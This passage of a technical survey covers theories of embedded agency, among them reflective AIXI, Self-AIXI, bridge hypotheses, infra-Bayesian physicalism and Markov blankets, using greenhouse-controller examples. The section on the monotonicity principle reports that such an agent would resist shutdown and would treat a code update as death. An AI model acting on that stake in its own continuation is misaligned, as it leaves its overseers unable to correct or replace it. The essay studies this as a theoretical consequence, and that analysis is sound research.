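A more basic remedy is to make sure that at least one of the agent's hypotheses generates its behaviour. Otherwise the agent may fail to learn a pattern in its own play. This happens when two copies of the joint agent play the game repeatedly, each considering only the two programs and caring only about its next reward. Both cooperate in round one, which moves the odds to 81 to 1, so both defect in round two. The two defections move the odds back to even, and the players alternate between cooperation and defection for ever. Neither learns the pattern, because neither program would produce it.

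Game theorists say that beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some weight to the truth. Adding the agent's decision rule to its list of hypotheses doesn't easily achieve this, because the longer list changes the agent's beliefs, which change its choices, and its new decision rule may again be missing from the list. Simulation doesn't help either, because if two players predict each other by running each other's programs, each simulation starts another without end, so neither player ever moves.

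In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) escape this loop with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had invented a decade earlier. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query. This one answers queries of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs this symbol, given this input, greater than p?" T may query the same oracle, and may even be the program making the query. By repeating the query with different values of p, a program can estimate T's probabilities to any desired precision without running T.

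A reflective oracle can handle a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, because it can answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose a program T queries the oracle on whether T is more than 50% likely to output A, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, and so would always answering no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs A with probability exactly 50%, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

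Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, although no one can tell how close the current guess is. An agent that uses one can therefore run as a program that keeps improving its answers while it has time. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than any shown so far for AIXI itself.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents of its kind. Wyeth and colleagues extend this work to agents that use Thompson sampling. These agents pick a hypothesis at random according to its weight, act for a while as though it were true, and then pick again. In any computable game, even one whose rules they don't know, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do much better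 by changing only its own strategy.

Reflective AIXI thus learns about environments that contain agents as capable as itself. It still takes its own action as an input, so its boundary is the same as AIXI's. When a program might never produce an output, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, which leaves none to represent the agent's death. A designer who wanted reflective AIXI to avoid being crushed by an anvil would have to add a state for being dead.

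### Self-AIXI keeps two sets of beliefs

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, models itself as well as its environment. It considers many policies that it might be following and updates their weights by observing its own actions. When planning, it chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, whereas AIXI assumes that it will take the best action at every future step.

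This shortcut can lead to far-sighted behaviour. At first, Self-AIXI improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. As the self-model learns to predict this improvement, each new choice improves on a policy that already looks one step ahead, so the effective horizon can keep growing. MuZero, a program that learned to play board and video games, works in a similar way.

Self-AIXI learns about its own policy, but under its prior (the weights it starts with), its policy is independent of its environment. The starting weight of a policy π combined with an environment ν is w(π) × w(ν), so actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. In the game, it would start with a weight of 0.25 on each of the four combinations of a mostly-C or mostly-D self with a mostly-C or mostly-D opponent. Playing C would make it 90% confident that it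 was a mostly-C player but would not change its beliefs about its opponent, so it would predict a 0.5 chance of the opponent playing C whether it played C or D itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves the general version of this result. An agent that forms hypotheses about itself and its world together, but starts with independent beliefs about the two, makes the same choices as an agent with a fixed boundary and a separate self-model. Joint hypotheses can therefore change the agent's choices only if its prior gives some pairings of self and world more weight than independence would.

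Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would come to act as well as AIXI, but their proof has gaps. It requires the agent's own policy to be among those the agent considers, and they gave no example in which this holds. Reflective oracles now provide one. The proof also requires that the agent's estimates of untried actions not be much worse than its estimates of the actions it takes. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this second requirement comes close to assuming the conclusion.

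His example, which he credits to a colleague known as Diffractor, is an agent that wants to swim to another island. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put is worth 6, and drowning is worth 0. Once in the water, the agent would certainly choose to swim. But if its self-model gives a 50% chance that it would swim and 50% that it would let itself sink, it values jumping in at 5, so it stays on the shore and never gets the experience that would correct its self-model. AIXI would jump, because it assumes it will make the best choice in the water.

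*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* confirms that the worry is serious by showing that a version of the disputed condition fails for the universal mixtures that AIXI-like agents use. The paper avoids the condition by having the agent plan further ahead as time passes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) accepts Wyeth's criticism and proposes a different repair, in which Self-AIXI acts at random a small fraction of the time. If it does so on 10% of steps and has two actions, it takes its preferred action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The paper proves, without the disputed assumption, that the agent's choices eventually come close to optimal. On the island, this agent would sooner or later jump in by accident and discover that it swims, though the same randomness would sometimes make it sink.

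### One prior for the agent and its world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops Self-AIXI's assumption of independence. Its agents' hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. When the agent takes action a after history h, it multiplies the weight of each universe λ by λ(a | h)/ρ(a | h), where ρ is the mixture of all the universes. Joint AIXI uses the same update, but the paper also constructs classes of universes that contain the agent itself, so the agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own behaviour converge to the truth.

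The paper measures how strongly a prior connects a policy with an environment by comparing the weight of the pair with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

```
S(λ) = log₂ ( w(λ) / ( w(π) × w(ν) ) )
```

In the game, the universe with two mostly-C players has a weight of 0.5. The mostly-C policy and the mostly-C opponent also have a weight of 0.5 each, so S is log₂(0.5/(0.5 × 0.5)), or one bit. The limits on total prediction error differ by the same amount. An agent with the joint prior can lose at most one bit while learning which universe it is in, but an agent with independent beliefs can lose up to two bits, because it has to learn about itself and its opponent separately.

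The paper gives a good reason for an agent to start with connected beliefs. Things in the world often resemble each other because they have a common origin, such as animals with shared genes or AI systems built from the same base model. Others arrive separately at the same solution to a problem. A universal prior automatically favours universes with such similarities, because they have shorter descriptions. Two unrelated 1,000-bit programs take about 2,000 bits to describe, but a 1,000-bit program and its copy take only slightly more than 1,000. The paper proves that a universal prior over universes always connects the agent with its world to some degree.

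These arguments don't guarantee that joint beliefs predict better in any particular world. The limits on error are only upper limits, and the paper gives cases in which a strongly connected prior makes exactly the same predictions as an independent one. The connected prior does at least as well on average, but that average weights each universe by the agent's own prior. An agent that expected its neighbours to resemble it would learn more slowly if they were different.

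Connected beliefs matter most when the agent plays the game against an exact copy of itself. An embedded agent that knows this expects the copy to make the same move, so it compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. A causal decision theorist would object that the copy's move doesn't depend on the agent's, so defecting earns the agent 1 more whatever the copy does.

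The evidential answer is compelling when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself in the same situation, because the two players can't choose differently. It is less convincing when the connection is looser. In the game with the two unknown programs, an agent that plays C because the expected earnings favour C is using a calculation that neither program contains, so its choice is not reliable evidence about the other player. The quality of evidence from an agent's own actions depends on how accurate its hypotheses are about what produces them, which is why so much of this work concerns including the agent's real decision rule in the mixture.

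*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for building its agents on evidential decision theory. The theory opens new routes to cooperation, and it suits current AI models, which learn conditional probabilities and don't easily allow a causal intervention. The first reason will persuade only readers who already think cooperation is the right choice in such cases, and the second is engineering convenience. The paper also describes the causal alternative, in which the agent updates its beliefs about universes on percepts alone. Wyeth and Hutter's intermediate mixture works this way, so a designer could accept the case for joint hypotheses and still reject evidential choice.

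The paper also concedes that a fixed-boundary agent can reproduce everything an agent with a joint prior does, if its designer gives it a single environment whose probabilities are exactly ρ(e | ha). This agent would cooperate with its copy too, but it would be certain about its environment and unable to explain why its moves matched the other player's. The two agents would behave differently if they explored by Thompson sampling, because the fixed-boundary agent would have only one hypothesis to sample. Its designer must also work out the connection between the agent and its world beforehand, whereas an agent with a joint prior can learn it from experience.

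The paper uses reflective oracles and a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to include the agents among their own hypotheses. The inductor is an oracle that programs can query about the mixture ρ, which is itself an average over programs that can query the inductor. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't redistribute the probability of programs that never answer. In exchange, every agent that uses it must have the same prior. Agents can also query it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan over an infinite future.

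### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

A joint agent divides by the probability of its own action, so in Demski and Garrabrant's choice between five and ten dollars it risks dividing zero by zero, which AIXI avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires that the mixture give every possible history a probability above zero, which is easy to arrange by including one universe in which everything happens at random.

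This makes the division possible, but the answer may be poor. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.999 to an accurate hypothesis under which it takes the ten with probability one in a million, and a weight of 0.001 to the random universe, where it takes the ten half the time. The accurate hypothesis then contributes about 0.000001 to the probability of taking the ten, and the random universe contributes 0.0005. When the agent considers taking the ten, the random universe therefore has 99.8% of the weight, and the agent judges the action almost entirely by what would happen there. If the average payoff there is less than five dollars, the agent takes the five again, which adds to its evidence that it is the sort of agent that takes the five.

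Wyeth raises the same issue for an agent that reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its future choices. He notes that division by zero can't occur in his version either, but leaves open what happens as the probabilities of some actions approach zero. An agent can keep these probabilities away from zero by sometimes taking each action at random, but it then faces the consequences of those actions.

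### Learning that one's actions go wrong

Wyeth's main proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines joint hypotheses, a reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's method of looking for the best current action while predicting its later ones. Its main advantage over AIXI is that it doesn't assume it will control its future actions.

He illustrates this with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning a high-radiation room is worth 10 if the robot acts as planned and nothing if it doesn't, and that cleaning a lower-radiation room is worth 8. AIXI plans as if it will act correctly, so it chooses the high-radiation room however often it has malfunctioned there. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its actions from its past behavior. If it has malfunctioned on 30%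 of its visits to the high-radiation room, it values that room at 7 and chooses the other one.

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence learns that its surroundings can interfere with its choices without passing through its senses, which a fixed boundary hides. Wyeth argues that the agent's predictions converge along the path it takes if an oracle machine can compute the environment, the agent's rule and the interference. If every action also keeps some minimum chance of occurring, the agent's choices become nearly optimal, provided the interference either adds random noise or takes control away completely.

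It doesn't handle a fault that consistently swaps two actions. If crossed wires turn "on" into "off", a greenhouse controller trying to raise the temperature still selects "on". Wyeth defends this by arguing that a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to take when it has control. That is reasonable for a theory of choice, but it leaves the greenhouse unheated. Wyeth and Hutter have a separate variant, hardened AIXI, that works out at every step which actions it originally selected, so it can treat the swap as part of the environment.

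The robot and swimmer examples favor opposite designs. An agent that trusts its future self will jump into the water, but will also keep walking into the hot room. One that predicts its future self from experience will avoid the room, but may never learn that it can swim. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will act almost optimally, and still be able to learn that its actions sometimes fail, if it starts out almost certain that it will keep following its own decision rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken because the proof overlooks that the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the theorem, but doubts that it is true as stated.

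Wyeth also finds that joint and separate beliefs are surprisingly similar with reflective oracles, since each gives any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. He concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. This is compatible with the emphasis that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* places on connected priors, because a fixed fraction makes little difference to predictions over a long history but can decide a single choice. In the first round of the game, the joint prior gives mutual cooperation a probability of 0.41 and the independent prior gives it 0.25. These differ by less than a factor of two, yet one agent cooperates and the other defects. The choice of prior matters most when the agent has little experience or can't repeat the decision.

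### What the designer still fixes

All these agents receive a history in which the designer has already labelled the actions and the percepts. None of them needs a bridge hypothesis, meaning a hypothesis about which physical events correspond to those symbols. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a universe writes actions and percepts on a single tape, but a code chosen in advance still determines where each one begins and ends. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, embed the agent much more fully, since the environment computes the agent and can modify it.

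The greenhouse register shows what this leaves out. Suppose the designer lists the register's number as a percept. Any of these agents can learn that the next reading matches whatever number it writes. A joint agent can also learn that controllers with its habits tend to write to their registers, and that their growers tend to notice. But it can't reclassify the register as part of its own memory, because the register's place in the history permanently marks it as a percept.

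In theory, the agents also have unlimited computing power. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain directly how an agent should use limited resources, since an unbounded agent has no reason to use a calculator or a notepad. A real controller might store its calculations in the register and come to depend on them, which would be a practical reason to count the register as part of itself. An unbounded agent would never have that reason, because it can compute everything internally.

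## Agents that must find themselves in a model of the physical world

A physicist's description of the greenhouse covers the air, the glass, the thermometer and a memory chip full of charged transistors, but doesn't mark any of them as the controller's input or output. An agent that reasoned from such a description could treat the register as another object and reclassify it whenever the evidence changed. But it would first have to work out which objects produce its data and which respond to its commands.

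Researchers at MIRI call this problem naturalised induction, where induction means predicting future data from past data. Bensinger notes that the standard idealisation of induction is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI is built on. Like AIXI, a Solomonoff inductor favours simple programs and treats the program that generates its data as separate from itself. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger describes the problem as the failure of such models to let reasoners treat their own computations as processes in the world.

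### Two identical cameras

Suppose the grower mounts two identical cameras in the greenhouse, one on the east wall and one on the west. One sends its pictures to the controller, and the other sends them to a recorder. The controller has a perfect physical model of everything the cameras will photograph, so it can predict that at noon the east camera will show a shaded bench and the west camera a sunlit one. It still can't predict which of these it will see, because the model doesn't specify which camera is its own.

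To make a prediction, the controller also needs a bridge hypothesis, such as "my picture is whatever the sensor in the east camera records". With one bridge for each camera, it has two complete hypotheses that share the same physics. If they start out equally likely and the cameras' pictures match all morning, they stay equally likely. A picture of a shaded bench at noon then rules out the west camera. Under a less reliable model, which gives shade a probability of 90% in the east and 20% in the west, the same picture raises the probability that the controller is seeing through the east camera from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

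If the model included the cables, the controller could see that the east camera feeds a computer running a certain program, but it would still have to know that it is that program. If the recorder ran an identical program on the west camera's pictures, the controller couldn't use the cables to work out which of the two programs it is.

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, trace the difficulty of locating an agent in a physical model to physics, which has no privileged observer. The laws of physics don't specify where an agent is, so one bridge rule has to translate physical quantities into the agent's observations, and another has to translate its actions into physical events, such as signals to a robot's motors.

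### What a theory of naturalised induction would need

Solomonoff's version of the problem specifies a set of possible environments, a distribution that weights them, and a way to score predictions. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asks what would replace each of these for an agent inside its world.

The set of environments should include only worlds that contain the agent, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to embed an algorithm. The set also has to include the real world, whose physics may be quite different from today's theories. Scoring is difficult because an embedded agent can change what it has to predict. A controller that switched off the lights could predict its pictures very easily, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as success. The distribution should favour simple worlds, which requires a measure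 of simplicity that applies to any structure a possible world might have.

An embedded agent also can't solve the problem the way Solomonoff's inductor does, by being larger than its environment. Suppose a designer limits an inductor to a thousand hypotheses, each of which may run for a million steps per turn. Simulating them all takes a billion steps per turn, and any world that contains the inductor must run for at least that long, so none of its hypotheses can describe such a world. Soares points out that such an inductor assigns its own existence a probability of zero. A real agent therefore has to reason about worlds it can't compute, which requires a theory of uncertainty about the results of calculations.

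Choosing actions adds another difficulty, which Soares illustrates with a game called Heating Up. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or take all ten if it finds the box's code, which requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Whether a clever agent could find the code while staying cool depends on its hardware. To score the agent, a theorist has to find it in the physical world and decide what it could have done there. Soares notes that the standard measure of performance for agents like AIXI can't describe this game, because it treats the agent's calculations as having no physical effects.

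### The cost of a bridge hypothesis

In Bensinger's toy example, an agent is in a grid of black, white and grey tiles but sees only a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow. One explanation of its data has complicated physical laws and a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. Another has much simpler laws and a more complicated bridge. Both fit the data, so the agent's choice depends on how it weighs the complexity of the laws against that of the bridge.

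Suppose the first explanation needs 300 bits for its physics and 10 for its bridge, and the second needs 100 and 250. The first is 40 bits shorter, so a simplicity prior strongly favours it. If the designer counted each bridge bit as half a bit, the totals would be 305 and 225, and the second would win. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger gives this dependence on how bridge bits are counted as one reason for calling bridge hypotheses extremely awkward. He also thinks it risky to draw a permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses, and worries that a scheme designed for one kind of brain would fail when the agent expanded onto new hardware.

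AIXI doesn't need a boundary between itself and its environment to model its observations. A single program in its mixture could compute the state of the whole world, then apply a function that finds AIXI's machine and reads off its input. This function, the last part of the program, is the bridge between the world model and AIXI's observations. The same approach doesn't work for actions, which still come from outside the hypothesis.

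Each extra bit needed to describe the bridge raises the limit on AIXI's prediction errors only slightly. Kosoy and Appel argue that extra bits can slow learning much more for agents with practical algorithms, which have to learn by acting. They give the example of a game in which an agent earns a reward only when it enters the right password. A password of 20 binary digits takes 20 bits to describe, but finding it by trial and error can take about a million attempts.

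Their deeper objection is that bridge rules distort what an agent finds plausible. A rule that reads observations from a robot's computer is about as long as one that reads them from a clump of dust in outer space, so before it has any data the agent considers itself about as likely to be dust. Kosoy and Appel also write that "Throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics," but the agent gives too much weight to hypotheses in which physics changes when its camera goes dark. This happens because "all pixels black" is a short description of the agent's data, even though the physical event is a towel landing on a complicated object.

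A Cartesian agent also takes its existence for granted, so it can't count a theory's ability to explain that existence as evidence for the theory. People use this kind of evidence when they accept evolution partly because it explains their existence, and they then use the theory to predict that bacteria will develop resistance to antibiotics.

### From a separate agent to bits on the world's tape

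Orseau and Ring took a different route. They didn't give the agent rules for finding itself, but gradually moved it into the environment until nothing remained outside. Their paper goes through four versions:

| Version | What can change the agent's code | What runs the code | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent | Nothing | An outside machine | None |
| Self-modifying agent | The agent | An outside machine | A fixed time per step and a fixed amount of memory |
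| Space-embedded agent | The environment | An outside machine that answers instantly | None |
| Space-time-embedded agent | The environment | The environment | The length of the first program, then whatever the environment allows |

The self-modifying agent outputs an action and the program it will use at the next step. Once the agent is embedded in space, it only proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will be. The agent then needs no separate observation channel, because the environment can write anything into its memory. The environment can also put particular programs at a disadvantage. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment.

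In the final version, the environment also carries out the agent's calculations. The agent's value is

```
V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [ γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]
             πₜ
```

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and ρ is the probability that the world produces it, given what came before. The function u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. AIXI picks a best action at every step, but this formula contains no maximum. The only choice comes at the start, when someone picks the initial program, π₁, that has the highest value among programs up to a certain length. Orseau and Ring accept that only the programmers make a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment.

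Orseau and Ring picture the agent as a square of cells in the Game of Life, containing a pattern that serves as its heart. The agent scores 1 for each step the heart survives. Suppose that, given what ρ implies about the surroundings, the heart's probability of surviving each step is 0.90 if unprotected and 0.95 behind a wall. An unprotected heart then lasts 9 further steps on average and a walled one lasts 19, so the programmer should build the wall. Once the world starts running, the agent may drift out of its original square, and the boundary may blur or disappear. After that, πₜ is just a window onto whichever part of the world the scoring function uses. Orseau and Ring allow this window to cover the entire environment.

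The framework can describe the Heating Up game, since the agent's calculations are physical events. It also avoids the question of how an agent should reason about itself. The formula ranks programs by their results, so the best program may or may not model itself.

Because of this neutrality, Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Given ρ, the formula ranks initial bit strings, but it doesn't show whether a highly ranked one will explore, predict its sensors or have anything we would recognise as sensors. Wyeth and Hutter could prove results about what joint AIXI learns because it still has a sequence of percepts to predict. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework may be a step backward for narrow AI because it hides the loop of action and observation.

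Soares has nearly the opposite complaint, that the framework assumes too much about the world. The programmer has to supply ρ, which already contains all the programmer's beliefs about the environment, so the framework explains little about how an agent inside the world should form its own. Both criticisms are fair. The formula defines the engineer's problem precisely but doesn't specify how π₁ should solve the agent's problem.

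Fallenstein and Soares worked on the agent's side of the problem. According to MIRI's summary of their work, *New paper* (2014), an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment can run into problems of self-reference. In their formal logic model, one naive approach allows an agent to put off an important task forever, because each version can reason that a later one will do it.

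### Locating an agent by its source code

Kosoy and Appel replace bridge rules with beliefs about which computations the world runs. Their agent is a program that has access to its own source code. If some physical process runs that code on a particular history of actions and observations, the world contains an instance of the agent with that history.

In the greenhouse, the controller would look for a process that runs its code. If the computer behind the east camera runs it and the recorder only stores pictures, the controller is at the east camera, and it needs no separate rule to establish this. If both devices run the code, there are two instances, and the agent chooses one policy for both. A hypothesis that contains no instances has little influence on the agent's decisions, because the agent's choices make no difference in it. Theories that explain the agent's existence therefore carry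 more weight in its decisions, as they do in human reasoning.

An agent of this kind has to be uncertain about what programs output, including its own program. Kosoy explains why with the sum 2 + 2. If the agent is certain that the answer is 4, the answer is 4 in every world it considers possible, and asking whether the world is calculating 2 + 2 becomes pointless. The question makes sense only if the agent can consider how the world would change if the answer were different. With ordinary probabilities, nearly every program would count as running, so the theory uses infra-Bayesian beliefs, which are sets of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst.

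The central piece of mathematics is the bridge transform. It starts with a joint belief about y, a complete list of what all the programs output, and x, the physical state of the world. It then adds α, the set of lists that can't be distinguished from y by examining the physical world. The physical state reveals every program's output if α contains only y, and reveals nothing about the outputs if α contains every possible list.

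The transform accepts a distribution over y, α and x if it passes two tests. First, the true list y must always belong to α. Second, if we use any rule to replace y with another list, then discard the cases in which the new list falls outside α, the result must be compatible with the original beliefs. This means the programs' outputs can change freely as long as the facts recorded in the physical world stay the same.

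The transform is easiest to follow with one program that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp in the greenhouse is lit 90% of the time if the output is 1 and 30% of the time if it is 0. The distance between these two distributions is 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the agent can give to the program not running is 1 minus this distance, or 0.4. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, the program might not be running anywhere. If it were lit only when the output was 1, the program would have to be running.

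Self-location also determines which memories an agent can trust. A rule that made the agent responsible for every copy of itself, including copies with false memories, would make learning impossible, because an agent must trust its memory to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat a history as real only if the world has run the agent's code on every earlier part of that history.

They also compare their method with the usual one, which fixes the boundary. The two methods give each policy the same loss when the agent has a Cartesian boundary and nothing simulates it on histories that never happen. They have not yet proved that their agents learn faster, although avoiding the overhead of bridge rules was a major motivation. Their definitions cover only finite sets and a finite number of steps.

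### The monotonicity principle

The lamp example puts an upper limit on the probability that the program is not running, but not on the probability that it is. A closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further computations. The bridge transform can therefore show that a computation is running but can never rule one out.

This has a strange effect on what the agent can want. Kosoy describes an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The world can run the agent's code in either room, in both or in neither. Suppose the agent considers the red room worse than not existing:

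| Where the world runs the agent | Loss the designer intended | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 10 | 12 |
| Red room only | 12 | 12 |
| Green room only | 4 | 6 |
| Both rooms | 6 | 6 |

The agent can never rule out that further computations are running, and it plans for the worst case. When it considers a world with neither room, it has to allow for a hidden red room, so it counts a loss of 12. The designer's preference for neither room over the red room therefore disappears. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that the loss can never go up when the world runs more computations, which they call the monotonicity principle.

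For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then always the worst outcome, and an extra copy can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel observe that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about more than its own experiences, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world full of suffering doesn't make things worse.

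The obvious objection to monotonicity is that people can imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be, or that the formalism may be wrong. They know of an easy way to avoid monotonicity, but it breaks the rule that a more detailed view of the world should sharpen the agent's beliefs, and they expect it to interfere with learning. Another suggestion is that an agent can never be certain what follows death, because it has never died before. People who prefer death to suffering would then be giving some weight to an afterlife. The last option is to accept monotonicity.

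None of these replies is very satisfying. The afterlife suggestion, for example, makes a preference about suffering depend on a belief that many people with that preference would reject. Kosoy has since called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. A later note in the essay suggests there are interesting ways to avoid it.

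Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical damage may be limited. If an AI system adopted a user's preferences in this distorted form, it would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something even worse, but a great deal would already have gone wrong before it faced that choice. The system might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible. Kosoy and Appel see little incentive for it to do this, except when it tries to satisfy several users by giving each a separate world.

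### An automaton inside a larger computation

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski and colleagues place the agent in the world by definition, instead of requiring it to find itself, and ask what its position implies. Their environment must be universal, meaning it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning the same rule updates every part of it from nearby parts. The Game of Life satisfies both conditions, though the region that affects a cell grows with time. A cell's value two steps later depends on a block of 25 cells.

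The agent is an automaton made of input, output and internal cells, with the clean interface described earlier. Its finite size limits how well it can achieve a goal that the paper calls interactivity:

```
interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)
```

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and in the second term the program can also use the agent's past. Behaviour here includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that only outputs zeros scores close to 0, because its future is simple. An agent whose next 1,000 bits are random also scores close to 0, because both terms are about 1,000. If an agent's next 1,000 bits are complicated but follow from its past, the first term is still near 1,000 but the second is small, so the score is high.

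The main theorem is that an agent's highest possible interactivity lies between αC and C, give or take a constant, where C is the agent's capacity and α is a fraction below 1. More capacity therefore allows more interactivity, though the lower limit may be weak because α can be small. A second theorem is that an agent that aims to maximize interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Lewandowski and colleagues separately claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, a thesis they describe as speculative.

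Nobody can compute K in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. A neural network observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and plans ten actions ahead. Two copies of a simple linear predictor forecast those ten actions. One copy stays frozen while the other keeps learning, and the network's score is the frozen copy's squared error minus the learning copy's. To score well, the network must choose actions that are hard to predict at first but easy to learn to predict.

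Networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, failed to sustain their scores, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep networks without this kind of nonlinear step succeeded by producing slowly changing waves. They improved a little with added width and much more with added depth. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten planned steps made the calculation effectively up to 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the instability caused by this depth may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed.

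These experiments test continual learning and provide no evidence about self-location. The network's inputs are its own outputs, so it has no external environment to distinguish itself from. The theory doesn't address self-location either, because a theorist chooses which cells are the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues compare their boundary to a Markov blanket but don't offer a method for finding one.

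### What each theory still fixes

All four approaches give up some of the fixed boundary, but each keeps something that the agent can't revise:

| Approach | What it fixes in advance | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge hypotheses | The agent's stream of data, and a prior over physical laws and bridges | Which physical events produce the data |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | The distribution ρ, the scoring function, and the location and maximum length of the first program | The best first program |
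| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | The source code, the sets of actions and observations, a prior and a loss function | Where, and how many times, the world runs the code |
| Embedded automata | The world's update rule and the agent's input, output and internal cells | How much the agent can learn |

Any learner seems to need a prior, but fixing its location is more restrictive. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the programmer has to write the first program into a particular part of the world, although the agent may later spread or move.

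Source code is the most flexible of these starting points because it doesn't specify where the agent is. But it keeps part of the old interface. Kosoy and Appel's program takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action, so its designer has already decided what kinds of things these are. The agent can discover which physical device delivers its observations, but it can't decide that observations were the wrong way to divide up its experience.

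Which computations the world is running may also depend on which agent is judging. If a hypothesis takes some mathematical fact for granted, the bridge transform always counts that fact as physically present. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may be less subjective than it looks, because once an agent has learned the hypothesis, its knowledge is part of the physical world, and another agent that understands that knowledge should agree that the fact is present. They leave a proof of such agreement for future work.

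Identifying an agent by its code also affects whether it survives an update. If the grower installs an update that changes how the controller responds to frost, the greenhouse stops running the old program. Under the old controller's theory, the new program is not a continuation of the old one unless it still runs the old code somewhere inside it. If the controller cares only about its own experiences, the monotonicity principle makes the update as bad as death.

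## Boundaries discovered in the world's dynamics

When the grower installs new code on the greenhouse controller, the same device still reads the same thermometer and drives the same heater. An observer who recorded only how things in the greenhouse affect one another might see no change in the controller's boundary. Some researchers hope to find agents this way, by searching a system's dynamics for places where an inside and an outside influence each other through only a few channels. If such places exist regardless of who is looking, an agent's boundary is a fact that its designer, or the agent itself, could get wrong.

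### The Markov blanket of a controller

The usual tool for this search is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for use with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Here is a network of five variables for one minute in the greenhouse:

```
air  →  reading  →  program  →  heater  ←  switch
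```

The program chooses a command after it gets the reading. The heater comes on if the program commands it or if the grower has turned on a switch on the wall. To find the program's blanket, we collect its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children, and its children's other parents. These are the reading, the heater and the switch, so only the air is left outside. Once we know the three blanket variables, the air temperature gives us no further information about the program:

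```
P(program, air | blanket) = P(program | blanket) × P(air | blanket)
```

The switch is included because, although it has no effect on the program, it gives us information about the program once we know the state of the heater. Suppose that at the current reading the program commands heat half the time, and that the switch is on 20% of the time, independently of the program. If the heater is on, the chance that the program commanded it is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If we then learn that the switch is off, the chance rises to 100%, and if we learn that it is on, the chance falls back to 50%.

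Statisticians use blankets to save work. In an example from Bruineberg and colleagues with 18 hidden variables, a statistician estimating one of them needs to average over only six of the others instead of all 17. This use doesn't imply that the variable is an agent. Every node in a network has a blanket, and the statistician has to pick a node before looking for its blanket. If we had picked the heater, its blanket would have been the program and the switch.

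### Sensory and active states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role. According to his free energy principle, living things persist by minimising free energy, an upper limit on how surprising their sensory input is under their model of the world. In active inference, the theory of perception and action that he and others built on this principle, a blanket separates an organism's internal states from external ones. The blanket consists of sensory states, which external states directly affect but internal states don't, and active states, for which the reverse is true.

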